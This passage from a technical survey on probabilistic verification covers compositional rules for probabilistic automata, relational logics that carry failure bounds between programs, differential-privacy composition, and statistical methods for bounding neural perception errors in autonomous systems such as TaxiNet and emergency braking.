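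*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends the assume-guarantee rules to these models. In its opening example, a sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. If that holds, a channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if that holds too, a receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7. Each statement holds for a certain set of parameter values, and the conclusion holds wherever these sets overlap. It may also hold outside the overlap. For one pair of automata, the rule proves the requirement only for values of a parameter p up to 0.1, although the requirement holds up to 1/9.

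They also prove a *monotonicity* rule. If raising a parameter never lowers the failure probability of any component, it never lowers that of the whole system, so it is enough to check the parameter's highest value.

In March 2026, the same researchers studied automata whose probabilities may vary within given sets, such as intervals. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) shows that the assume-guarantee rules remain valid if each set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and if the unknown probabilities are allowed to change during a run in response to what has happened so far.

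The second condition is surprising, because keeping the probabilities fixed sounds like the easier case. On its own, with a fixed error rate, the sensor with two readings has a failure probability of at most 0.25. In the combined model, another component may change state between the two readings, so the readings happen in different combined states and their error rates can differ. The failure probability can then reach 0.81, which exceeds the bound for the sensor alone.

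Neither of these two papers reports experiments, so it is unknown how tight the bounds are on realistic systems. The 2026 paper does identify a practical problem with how researchers commonly combine two interval models. They multiply the limits for each pair of outcomes and treat the results as separate intervals, which loses the dependencies between the pairs. In the paper's example, one component reaches a certain state with probability at most 0.9, but the combined intervals allow 0.95, so a guarantee that holds for the component can fail in the combined model. Mertens and colleagues avoid this by allowing only mixtures of the combinations that the two components can actually produce.

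## Carrying a failure bound from one program to another

Sometimes the program with a proven failure bound isn't the program that will run. A proof may assume perfect random numbers while the software uses a pseudorandom generator. A team may verify the robot with a camera that mislabels 10% of foggy scenes, then install one that mislabels 13%. For a program as small as the robot's, we can redo the calculation, and the failure probability rises from 0.004412 to 0.005006. For a large proof, it is easier to keep the old bound, show that the real program behaves almost like the verified one, and add an allowance for the difference.

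### Measuring how close two programs are

The *total variation distance* between two programs is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the two robots, this distance is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, because they differ only in how often they mislabel a foggy scene. The real robot therefore fails with probability at most 0.004412 + 0.003 = 0.007412.

A more flexible measure uses two numbers. The real program is *(ε, δ)-close* to the ideal one if every event A satisfies

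Pr_real[A] ≤ e^ε × Pr_ideal[A] + δ.

For programs that always halt, (0, δ)-closeness means that the total variation distance is at most δ. With δ = 0, the factor e^ε plays the same role as ρ did when operating conditions differed from test conditions. The new camera multiplies the probability of a wrong label in fog by 1.3 and makes no other label more likely, so e^ε = 1.3 and ε is about 0.262. The bound is 1.3 × 0.004412 = 0.005736, which is much closer to the true value of 0.005006.

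When ε is above 0, the direction of the comparison matters. The ideal robot is also close to the real one, with a factor of only 0.90/0.87, or about 1.034, because right labels in fog are slightly more common in the ideal program. Using this factor by mistake would give a false bound of 0.00456.

The definition comes from differential privacy, which compares two runs of the same program on databases that differ in one person's data. Most of the tools below therefore come from privacy research, but their rules also apply to two different programs.

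### Couplings

We can prove that two programs are close without comparing every event by running them side by side and using the same randomness for both. A *coupling* is a joint distribution of two random runs that preserves the distribution of each. For the two cameras in fog, we can draw one whole number u uniformly from 1 to 100. The ideal camera errs if u is at most 10, and the real camera errs if u is at most 13. Each camera keeps its error rate, but their labels differ only when u is 11, 12 or 13, which has probability 0.03.

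Drawing a separate number for each camera would also be a coupling, but the labels would then differ with probability 0.204. The choice of coupling does not change the programs, so a proof can use whichever is more useful.

If a coupling ensures that the ideal program fails whenever the real one does, the real program's failure probability is at most the ideal one's. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues use this fact in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) to prove that two distributions are equal, by comparing the probability of one outcome at a time.

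### The logic apRHL

The logic apRHL (approximate probabilistic relational Hoare logic) builds approximate couplings one program step at a time. Its judgments have the form

```
real ~(ε, δ) ideal : Φ ⟹ Ψ
```

Here Φ and Ψ are conditions on a pair of states, one from each program. For example, Φ could require both robots to start at the same speed, and Ψ could state that if the real robot fails, the ideal one fails too. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues (2016), in *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy*, define the judgment using two joint distributions, J1 and J2, over pairs of final states:

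- In J1, the real program's state has its correct distribution.
- In J2, the ideal program's state has its correct distribution.
- Every pair that can occur in either satisfies Ψ.
- J1 is (ε, δ)-close to J2.

With the Ψ just mentioned, the failure bound carries over in four steps:

```
Pr[real fails] = Pr_J1[real fails]
               ≤ e^ε × Pr_J2[real fails] + δ      (J1 is close to J2)
               ≤ e^ε × Pr_J2[ideal fails] + δ     (by Ψ)
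               = e^ε × Pr[ideal fails] + δ
```

The sequence rule adds both numbers separately:

```
real1 ~(ε1, δ1) ideal1 : Φ ⟹ R
real2 ~(ε2, δ2) ideal2 : R ⟹ Ψ
-------------------------------------------------------------
real1; real2 ~(ε1 + ε2, δ1 + δ2) ideal1; ideal2 : Φ ⟹ Ψ
```

As in aHL, the second premise must hold from every pair of states that satisfies R, so average closeness isn't enough.

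The main sampling rule covers Laplace noise. Suppose both programs draw a value with noise parameter η, one around m1 and the other around m2. The probability of a value v is proportional to exp(−η × |v − m|), so moving the centre from m1 to m2 changes it by a factor of at most e^(η × |m1 − m2|). The proof can therefore treat the two values as equal, with ε = η × |m1 − m2|. Alternatively, it can treat the noise as equal, with ε = 0, but the values then differ by m1 − m2.

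The basic rule for `if` requires both programs to take the same branch. According to *SuperDP* (2026), a newer logic called eRHL relaxes this kind of requirement and can prove every true claim of differential privacy. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) avoids relational rules by turning a randomized program into a deterministic one that simulates two runs. An ordinary Hoare logic can then check the new program. This resembles the use of a ghost variable to translate aHL proofs.

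### Why δ matters more than ε for rare failures

Suppose the robot measures its distance from the obstacle 100 times per run. Each reading is in whole millimetres and has Laplace noise with parameter 0.01, so a typical error is about 100 mm. The team has proved a failure probability of 0.0001, but a mechanic mounted the sensor 1 mm from its intended position.

By the sampling rule, treating the real and ideal readings as equal costs ε = 0.01 each time, with δ = 0. Once the readings are equal, both programs make the same decisions. Over 100 readings the costs add up to ε = 1, and the real robot fails with probability at most

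e^1 × 0.0001 = 0.000272.

Total variation distance gives a much worse result here. It is about 0.005 for one reading, so adding it up over 100 readings gives δ = 0.5 and a useless bound of 0.5001. Computed directly for all 100 readings together, the distance is about 0.04, which is still 400 times the original failure probability.

δ allows for the worst case, in which the entire difference between the programs consists of failures. ε can only scale up the failure probability that the ideal program already has. An ε of 0.1 raises a failure bound of 0.0001 to about 0.00011, while a δ of 0.1 raises it to 0.1001. δ has to be at most one in ten million per step to raise that bound by no more than a tenth over 100 steps.

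If an event can happen in the real program but has probability zero in the ideal one, multiplying that zero by e^ε still gives zero, so δ must be at least the event's probability in the real program. This is one of the main difficulties when the ideal program is a learned simulator, as a later section discusses.

### Advanced composition

Adding up ε assumes that every step pushes towards failure as hard as it can. *Advanced composition*, a theorem from differential privacy, uses the fact that the effects of many steps partly cancel. If each of n steps is (ε, δ)-close, then for any ω between 0 and 1 the whole sequence is (ε*, δ*)-close, with

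```
ε* = ε × √(2n × ln(1/ω)) + n × ε × (e^ε − 1)
δ* = n × δ + ω
```

For 100 steps with ε = 0.01, δ = 0 and ω = 0.000001, this gives

ε* = 0.01 × √(200 × 13.8155) + 100 × 0.01 × 0.01005 = 0.526 + 0.010 = 0.536.

The failure bound is then e^0.536 × 0.0001 + 0.000001, or about 0.000172.

| Steps | ε by adding | ε by advanced composition | Bound by adding | Bound by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
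| 10 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.000111 | 0.000119 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.536 | 0.000272 | 0.000172 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.763 | above 1 | 0.000584 |

For 10 steps, plain addition is better. With these values of ε and ω, advanced composition gives the smaller total ε from 29 steps on, because its main term grows with the square root of the number of steps.

To see why the theorem holds, take δ = 0 and divide a run's probability in the real program by its probability in the ideal one. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of n terms, one for each step, and each term lies between −ε and ε. In the real program, a term averages at most ε × (e^ε − 1), which is about 0.0001 when ε = 0.01. As with the hare's jumps and rests, the sum is far above its average only if unusually many of its terms are high, and it exceeds ε* with probability at most ω. Every other run is at most e^ε* times as likely in the real program as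 in the ideal one. So the real failure probability is at most e^ε* times the ideal one, plus ω.

The choice of ω matters because ω is added to δ. If the ideal program failed with probability one in a billion, using ω = 0.000001 would give a bound of about one in a million, whereas plain addition gives 2.7 in a billion. A smaller ω fixes this but makes ε* slightly larger.

The formula gives a looser bound than necessary. For the misplaced sensor, an exact calculation shows that the real failure probability can be at most about 0.000147. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues mention a provably optimal version of the theorem but use the simpler one.

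### What advanced composition requires

Each step must be close after every possible history, as in the sequence rule. If hard braking shifts the sensor by a further 20 mm, the calculation has to use a larger ε for all readings after hard braking.

The steps must also be close in both directions, which plain addition doesn't require. For example, the ideal program might restart the robot's software with probability 0.00995 in each of 100 steps, while the real program never does. The robot fails with probability 0.000272 if its software is never restarted, and never fails otherwise. The ideal program gets through all 100 steps without a restart with probability 0.368, so its failure probability is 0.368 × 0.000272 = 0.0001, compared with 0.000272 for the real program.

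At every step, the real program is (0.01, 0)-close to the ideal one, since "no restart" has probability 1 in the real program and e^−0.01 in the ideal one. Plain addition gives the exact bound, 0.000272, while advanced composition would give 0.000172, which is too low. Advanced composition doesn't apply here because it requires closeness in both directions, and the ideal program isn't (0.01, 0)-close to the real one: a restart is possible in the ideal program but impossible in the real one. The misplaced sensor doesn't cause this problem, because moving the centre of Laplace noise has the same effect in both directions.

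Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues add advanced composition to apRHL as a rule for loops with at most n rounds. Each round must preserve the same condition on the pair of states, with the same ε and δ. To avoid repeating the theorem's difficult proof, they treat J1 and J2 as the outputs of a single private program whose secret input is one bit, and apply the theorem to that program. This argument needs closeness in both directions, but they state the rule with only one, so anyone who uses it to compare two different programs should also check the reverse direction.

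### Paying only for the step that matters

A well-chosen coupling can give a tighter privacy bound than advanced composition. The *Above Threshold* algorithm works like the earlier Sparse Vector algorithm but reports only the first answer above the threshold. Plain addition gives a bound on privacy loss that grows with the number of answers, but Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues prove that the total loss is ε however many answers there are.

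The proof handles one possible output at a time, say "answer 7". Raising the second run's noisy threshold by 1 adds ε/2 to the privacy bound. For the other answers, the proof uses the same noise in both runs, which adds nothing. The true answers differ by at most 1 between the two databases, so an answer below the threshold in the first run is also below the raised threshold in the second. Only answer 7 needs a different coupling, which adds another ε/2. A separate rule then combines the proofs for all outputs without adding up their ε, though it does add up their δ. A failure bound needs only one such proof, since "failure" is the only outcome of interest.

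### Programs that are close only most of the time

Two programs may be close only as long as nothing unusual happens. For example, the real and ideal sensors might agree to within 1 mm unless the sensor overheats. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues handle such cases by combining apRHL with aHL. The apRHL proof assumes that the unusual event doesn't happen, and an aHL proof bounds the event's probability by some δ′. The combined result is

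- (ε, δ + δ′)-closeness if the event concerns the real program
- (ε, δ + e^ε × δ′)-closeness if it concerns the ideal program.

In the example with 100 readings, a δ′ of 0.00001 raises the bound from 0.000272 to 0.000282 in the first case and to 0.000299 in the second. The second rule may still be more practical, because we know most about the ideal program.

The Propose-Test-Release algorithm shows how this works in a privacy proof. It can release an exact answer about a database, but only if changing one person's data wouldn't change the answer. It counts how many records would have to change to alter the answer, and adds Laplace noise with parameter ε to this count. It then releases the answer only if the noisy count exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε + 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, this threshold is about 14.8.

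The noise raises the count by ln(1/δ)/ε or more with probability at most δ. When it raises the count by less than that, the program releases an answer only if the true count is above 1, so a neighbouring database would give the same answer. The noisy count contributes ε to the privacy bound and the chance of excessive noise contributes δ, so the algorithm is (ε, δ)-private.

The paper's largest example uses both accuracy-dependent reasoning and advanced composition. An adversary chooses queries one at a time, and the algorithm reports which noisy answers lie between two noisy thresholds. If the noisy thresholds are far enough apart, only the reported queries add to the privacy loss. aHL bounds the probability that the thresholds are too close, and advanced composition adds up the privacy loss from the reported queries. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues checked the proof in EasyCrypt.

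### Approxis: credits for the difference between programs

In apRHL, ε and δ are fixed numbers attached to a judgment, which causes the same loss of precision as the fixed index in aHL. After the weather draw, the judgment for the two cameras has to hold in fog, so its δ is 0.03. The bound for the real robot is then 0.034412 rather than 0.007412.

*Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Haselwarter, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by extending error credits to pairs of programs. Its logic, Approxis, handles only ε = 0, so a credit is an allowance for δ. The logic's composition theorem lets the allowance for the rest of the program depend on an earlier draw and counts only the average allowance. If the allowance is 0.03 in fog and 0 in clear weather, the average is again 0.003.

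The allowance can also depend on the consequences of a wrong label. When only the real camera errs in fog, the real robot relies on a backup sensor that fails with probability 0.20, while the ideal robot brakes and fails with probability 0.002. The allowance for this case therefore needs to cover only the difference, 0.198, and the total allowance is 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.198 = 0.000594. Adding it to 0.004412 gives 0.005006, the exact answer.

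A typical Approxis rule compares a draw from K values with a draw from a larger number of values, M. The proof may treat the results as equal if it spends (M − K)/M credits to exclude the extra values. One application is a standard result in cryptography, the *PRP/PRF switching lemma*. A random function on N values may give the same output for two different inputs, but a random permutation never does. After i different queries, the function still draws from N values and the permutation from the N − i unused ones, so the next query costs i/N. Over Q queries the cost is at most

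Q(Q − 1) / (2N),

the same formula as for repeated hash codes. Anyone who has proved a failure bound for a system that uses a random function can add this amount and replace the function with a permutation, which is a better model of a block cipher. For 2^32 queries (about 4.3 billion), the addition is around 3 × 10⁻²⁰ with 128-bit blocks, but 0.5 with 64-bit blocks. Several published proofs of this lemma contained mistakes. Haselwarter and colleagues checked theirs in the Coq proof assistant, since renamed Rocq.

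Approxis can also prove that two programs have exactly the same distribution, even if one has a loop with no fixed limit. For example, it can prove that the earlier program, which redraws three random bits until they give one of six values, is equivalent to rolling a die. The proof uses error amplification, as in Eris, and any failure bound for one program then holds unchanged for the other. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier relational logic could prove such an equivalence with couplings.

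### A separation logic with both kinds of credit

Clutch-DP, a 2026 successor, gives a proof separate credits for ε and for δ (Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues, *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)*). The proof can split and save both kinds of credit, as in Eris. If a proof starts with ε and δ credits and shows that both programs return the same result, the first program is (ε, δ)-close to the second.

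Because credits are resources, a proof can recover some of them. In the proof for Above Threshold, a comparison with the threshold uses up ε credits only if the noisy answer is above it. Otherwise the proof recovers them and can use them for the next query. This works even if an analyst chooses each query after seeing the previous results. If a program stores its noisy answers, its proof uses credits only once for each distinct query.

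The program can also track the budget as it runs. A *privacy filter* stores the remaining ε in a variable and blocks any step that would use more than is left. In one example, a program makes a rough count for each item on a list and adds a precise count only if the rough one is high enough. Suppose there are 100 items, each rough count uses 0.001 of ε, and each precise count uses 0.01. Allowing for every possible count would require ε = 1.1. If only 10 items need a precise count, a budget of 0.2 is enough. The guarantee of 0.2 holds even if more items qualify, because the filter blocks any count that would exceed the budget.

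All the rules of Clutch-DP have machine-checked proofs in Rocq, whereas users of EasyCrypt's version of apRHL have to trust that its rules are correct. While working on their examples, Haselwarter and colleagues found an error in EasyCrypt's rule for Laplace noise. A user-contributed privacy proof of report-noisy-max had accidentally relied on that error.

Clutch-DP doesn't support advanced composition, so for the misplaced sensor it can get 0.000272 by addition, but it can't use the theorem that gives 0.000172. It is also an open question whether its δ credits can be averaged over outcomes in general, as they can in Approxis. Like ordinary Eris, it ignores endless runs.

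## Entering a neural network's measured error rates

Earlier sections assumed that the camera errs with probability 0.01 in clear weather and 0.10 in fog. If a neural network produces the labels, engineers have to estimate these probabilities from labelled test images, because they can't determine them by reading the network's code.

### From error counts to a total

The usual procedure has five steps:

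1. Divide the states into bins, such as clear weather and fog.
2. Count the network's errors on test images from each bin.
3. Put a confidence interval on each bin's error rate.
4. Widen the interval if the error rate varies within the bin.
5. Enter the result in a program logic, as the index of a random draw, or in a model checker, as an interval for a transition probability.

Suppose the robot's camera mislabels 10 of 1,000 clear images and 20 of 200 fog images. The observed error rates are 0.01 and 0.10, but the true rates may be higher. The *exact binomial upper limit* (or Clopper–Pearson limit) is the error rate at which the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer equals a small chosen value. A camera with an error rate of 0.0183 makes 10 errors or fewer in 1,000 images with probability 0.025, so 0.0183 is the clear-weather limit at 97.5% confidence. The fog limit at the same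 confidence is 0.150. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of falling below the true rate, and these chances add up to 5%, so we can have 95% confidence that both limits hold.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) computes such limits from the beta distribution. In a spreadsheet, `BETA.INV(0.975, 11, 990)` gives the clear-weather limit and `BETA.INV(0.975, 21, 180)` gives the fog limit. The last two arguments are the number of errors plus one and the number of correct labels.

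In both kinds of weather a wrong label is more dangerous than a right one, so the upper limits are the cautious choice:

```
clear    0.9817 × 0.002  +  0.0183 × 0.05   =   0.00288
fog      0.850  × 0.002  +  0.150  × 0.20   =   0.0317
total    0.9 × 0.00288   +  0.1 × 0.0317    =   0.00576
```

With 95% confidence, the robot's failure probability is at most about 0.0058, compared with 0.004412 if the observed rates were exact. This bound treats the probability of fog and the figures for the brake and the backup sensor as known. If all six figures came from tests and the allowed 5% chance of error were split equally among them, the camera's limits would rise to about 0.020 and 0.16. That change alone would raise the bound on the failure probability to about 0.0061.

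An aHL proof needs only one limit that holds in both clear weather and fog. The clear-weather rate is almost certainly far below that limit, so the fog limit can use nearly all of the 5%. This lowers the fog limit to 0.142 and makes the aHL total 0.144.

The calculation also shows which images to collect next. If the observed rates stay the same, 1,000 more fog images lower the total from 0.0058 to about 0.0051, while 1,000 more clear images lower it only to about 0.0056.

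The limit of 0.150 bounds the average error rate over the fog in the test images. Suppose a curve fitted to those images rises from an error rate of 0.07 in light fog to 0.13 in dense fog. The rate at the worst density is then at most 0.06 above the average, so the limit rises to 0.210 and the total becomes 0.00695. The robot needs this wider limit if it may meet denser fog more often than the testers did. The backup sensor's 0.20 must then also hold at every density.

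### How many images a small error rate needs

The earlier formula for failure-free tests, ln(1/α)/β, also applies to labelled images. To support an error rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, a network has to label ln(20) / 0.000001, or about 3 million, images without a mistake. It needs about 4.7 million images if it makes one mistake and 6.3 million if it makes two.

A camera that takes ten images a second collects 3 million in about 83 hours. But binomial limits assume independent images, and neighbouring frames from one drive share the same road, light and obstacle. If the 3 million frames come from 500 drives, counting drives is safer. If 500 independent drives contain no errors, that supports only the claim that the probability of an error in a new drive is at most 0.006.

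### TaxiNet: a confusion matrix inside a model checker

Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet looks at camera images and estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and in which direction it is heading. A controller uses the estimates to steer. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analyse the whole system without modelling the camera or the network's 24 layers. They replace both with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the network gives each answer in each true state. For the heading, 11,108 test images give these frequencies:

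| True heading | Images | Network: straight | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar matrix covers five ranges of distance from the centreline. Păsăreanu and colleagues enter the frequencies in PRISM as transition probabilities, and PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The model's size depends on the number of possible answers, not on the size of the network, so the method also works for very large networks. One query over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

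The analysis assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images are independent samples from it. Each row of the matrix is an average over the lighting and weather in the data. To keep the model small, Păsăreanu and colleagues also treat errors in position and heading as independent, although both come from the same image. As with the robot's camera and backup sensor, a shared cause such as glare could make the joint error rate much higher than the product of the two separate rates.

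Observed frequencies can be lower than the true error rates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities. FACT could handle only four steps within a two-hour limit. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as a right one. But an error that never occurs in 2,101 images could still have a probability as high as 0.0014 at 95% confidence, which is not negligible when the network reads the heading again at every step.

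A run-time guard improves the results by rejecting images when the activity inside the network matches patterns typical of earlier mistakes. The camera then takes another image. About 82% of the test images pass, and on these the accuracy for heading rises from 70% to 76%. In the model, every new image has the same probability of passing, regardless of earlier rejections, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. In practice, whatever spoiled one image will often spoil the next, so the system will give up more often than the model predicts.

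### Intervals for emergency braking

Cleaveland and colleagues built an interval MDP for a braking car from two parts. The first models the car's movement, with a nondeterministic choice wherever a bin doesn't determine the car's exact position. The second contains the detection intervals, which they computed as exact binomial intervals and then widened.

Their theorem assumes that the movement model covers everything the real car can do and that, in each bin, the widening is at least as large as the true variation in the detection rate. Then, with confidence at least 1 − α, the car's true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the lowest and highest values that the model checker computes. The proof shows that if every interval contains the true detection probability at every distance in its bin, the real car's behaviour is among those the model allows. A union bound over the bins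 limits the probability that any interval is wrong to α.

Nobody has proved that the condition on the widening holds for a real detector. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the variation from a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape fitted to all the images. Failures only at 31 metres, say because of a reflection, would hardly change that curve. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the condition largely held in their case studies and leave the theory to future work.

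A realistic test used YOLO11, an object detector from 2024, in the driving simulator CARLA. Its 181,000 images came from 500 drives towards a parked car at a constant 6 metres per second. The braking system was then active in 500 further runs, which started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the measured probability of avoiding a collision is 34%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 38%. The table shows when each model's range contained this interval.

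| Model | Range contains the measured interval |
|---|---|
| binomial intervals with widening | at every bin width |
| binomial intervals without widening | only with narrow bins |
| the logistic curve's own confidence intervals | not with narrow bins |
| observed rates without intervals | never |

A wider bin contains more images, which narrows the binomial interval, but the detection rate varies more across the bin, so the interval needs more widening.

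If the condition on the widening holds, the intervals are per-state guarantees, where "state" means the distance to the obstacle. The model also assumes that detection depends only on this distance, so it draws a new detection at each distance regardless of whether the last frame was a miss. But a detector that misses a dark car in one frame will probably miss it in the next, and such runs of misses are what cause crashes. In CARLA, the model's range was wide enough despite this assumption.

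Peper and colleagues test whether such intervals still hold in a new environment by collecting new data there and computing, for each state, the probability that the true error rates lie within the old intervals. They tried this on a simulated agent steering towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The median probability over all states was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original environment, and 0 in ten environments with a strong bias in the estimates. They left out milder shifts because they couldn't tell whether the old safety bound still held there. The median is also a weak basis for a guarantee, since up to half of the states may score lower and a single bad state can cause a failure.

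The same caution applies to how their algorithm splits α. In an example with about 1,000 states and 11 possible estimates per state, it divides α among the 11 intervals of one state. For joint confidence in the whole model, it would have to divide α among the intervals of all the states.

### Scenarios in any order

TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but in only 53.87% of dark ones. A single confusion matrix hides this difference, so in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) build one for each environment condition. A *scenario* is a condition together with a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark.

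They summarise a scenario by its effect from each starting state. Their small worked example has two ordinary states, s1 and s2:

```
              ends in s1    ends in s2    error
from s1          0.6           0.2         0.2
from s2          0.2           0.7         0.1
```

The four numbers on the left form a matrix A, and the error column is a vector b. If x lists the probabilities of the starting states, the scenario fails with probability x · b. Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

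(A1 A2, b1 + A1 b2),

because a run can fail in the first scenario, or survive it and fail in the second. This calculation is exact for the model. Given linear constraints on x, a linear program finds the starting distribution with the highest error probability. A designer can also work backwards and ask which starting distributions keep the error below a chosen limit.

For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues join two scenarios of 20 steps each. They require the aircraft to start centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, and look for the worst distribution that satisfies this.

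| Lighting | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| one pooled matrix throughout | 0.307 |

The pooled matrix gives a figure ten times too high for an airport in daylight and far too low for one at night. Using it amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random from one step to the next, which does not happen at any airport.

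The second case study is a simulated model race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. Starting from a similarly good position, it fails with probability up to 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. The probability is higher, up to 0.514, over a right turn, two straights and a left turn, presumably because the car comes out of the right turn badly placed for the left one.

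#### A rule for unknown sequences

Often nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance, or how many there will be. For this, Watson and colleagues use a Hoare-style statement

{φ} C {ψ} {ε},

where φ and ψ are conditions on probability distributions. It means that from every starting distribution satisfying φ, the scenario C fails with probability at most ε, and the surviving runs have a distribution that satisfies ψ. If ψ implies the precondition of the next scenario, which has error bound ε′, the two together fail with probability at most

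1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

This is the same formula as Xie's sequence rule for aHL. It is valid here even though ε′ is an average, because ε′ is averaged over the runs that survived the first scenario.

If several scenarios preserve the same condition φ, and each fails with probability at most ε, then any k of them in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. To find a suitable φ, Watson and colleagues pick a value of ε and let φ contain every distribution from which each scenario fails with probability at most ε. The solver Z3 then checks whether the distribution of runs that did not fail always satisfies φ. If it doesn't, the search continues with a larger ε.

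In the small example, the condition "neither state has probability above 0.7" works. The worst start has probability 0.7 in s1 and 0.3 in s2, so ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper prints 0.15, which this start exceeds.) Repeating the scenario shows how far the rule is from the exact worst case:

| Repetitions | Rule | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.428 | 0.407 |
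| 10 | 0.845 | 0.802 |

The gap arises because the rule charges the worst permitted start every time, while the real survivors move towards the safer state s2.

The rule gives mixed results on the case studies. For bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, so the probability of any failure in ten scenarios is at most 0.096. For an arbitrary mix of bright and dark, ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 0.84 after five scenarios. For the race car, ε is 0 on straights alone, 0.13 if the track may also contain right turns, and 0.74 once left turns are allowed. Even a bound as poor as 0.74 is somewhat useful to a designer, since it points to left turns as what to fix.

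Joining summaries is also fast. Watson and colleagues computed all the TaxiNet summaries in about 80 seconds and could then combine them with almost no further computation, while PRISM needed 482 seconds for a single chain of 64 bright scenarios.

The matrices contain observed frequencies without confidence intervals, so even the exact results describe the test images rather than the aircraft. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) similarly criticizes this line of work for offering no guarantee for a finite number of samples.

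### Sets of labels instead of single labels

*Conformal prediction* changes the network's output instead of measuring its error rate. The network returns a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.01, an engineer might take 999 labelled images and score how poorly the network rated the true label of each. The 990th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the network returns every label whose score is at most the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so the true label is in the set with probability at least 990/1,000.

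A robot could brake whenever "obstacle" is in the set, though it would sometimes brake for nothing. But the 1% is an average over all images. If only a tenth of them show an obstacle, the robot may fail to brake for up to 10% of obstacles. An engineer can bring this down to 1% by calibrating only on images that show an obstacle. That figure is still an average over all weather, so if a tenth of these images are foggy, the set may omit "obstacle" in 10% of the foggy ones.

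*Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) carries such sets through a whole program using *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program on sets of possible values. If a program adds two handwritten digits and the network returns {3} for one and {1, 7} for the other, the program returns {4, 10}. If each of the two input sets omits the true digit with probability at most 0.01, then by the union bound the output set omits the true sum with probability at most 0.02. The output set is always valid, but it can grow until it contains almost every answer. The paper therefore adds further conformal steps at intermediate points when the full program is known in advance. In tests on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the sets stayed reasonably small.

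For systems that act over time, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with *reachability analysis*, which computes every state a system can reach if its errors stay within given limits. The method divides the state space into regions and, for each recorded run, takes the largest perception error in each region. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a limit for each region, and a union bound over the regions ensures that a new run exceeds any of the limits with probability at most α. If no state reachable within these limits is unsafe, a new run fails with probability at most α.

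Splitting α among more terms in the union bound requires more recorded runs. In one example from Geng and colleagues, a simulated car has to climb a hill in 90 steps, using a camera to find its position. With α = 0.05, a separate limit for each step would leave 0.05/90 per step, and conformal prediction needs at least 1,799 runs to give any finite limit at that level. Geng and colleagues had 1,500. With one limit for each of seven regions, 139 runs are enough. Their reachable sets were about 21% smaller than those of the best competing method, which adjusts its limits over time, but the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48.

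Because each score covers a complete run, this approach doesn't assume that errors in successive frames are independent, which is an advantage over the interval model for braking. The guarantee is still an average, and it holds only for the distribution of starting points and the controller that produced the data, so a new route planner would invalidate it. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) warns that deliberate tampering can also invalidate it, since even small changes to an image may make the calibration data unrepresentative of the data met in use. Like the merged figures discussed earlier, α accounts for chance in both the calibration data and the next run, so a particular calibrated system may do slightly worse than promised. In the hill example, the perception errors stayed within the limits in 94.7% to 96.1% of the test runs, against a target of 95%.

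### Proving a network right on a region of inputs

Formally verifying the network itself gives a per-state guarantee without sampling. A verifier takes a region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph, and tries to prove that the network gives them all the same label.

One method follows the range of each value through the network. Suppose a tiny network computes the score 2a − b from two pixels, a and b, and answers "obstacle" if the score is positive. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the score lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so every image in this region gets the label "obstacle". If they all really show an obstacle, the network's index on the region is 0. In a deep network, the calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the proof may fail even when the label never changes.

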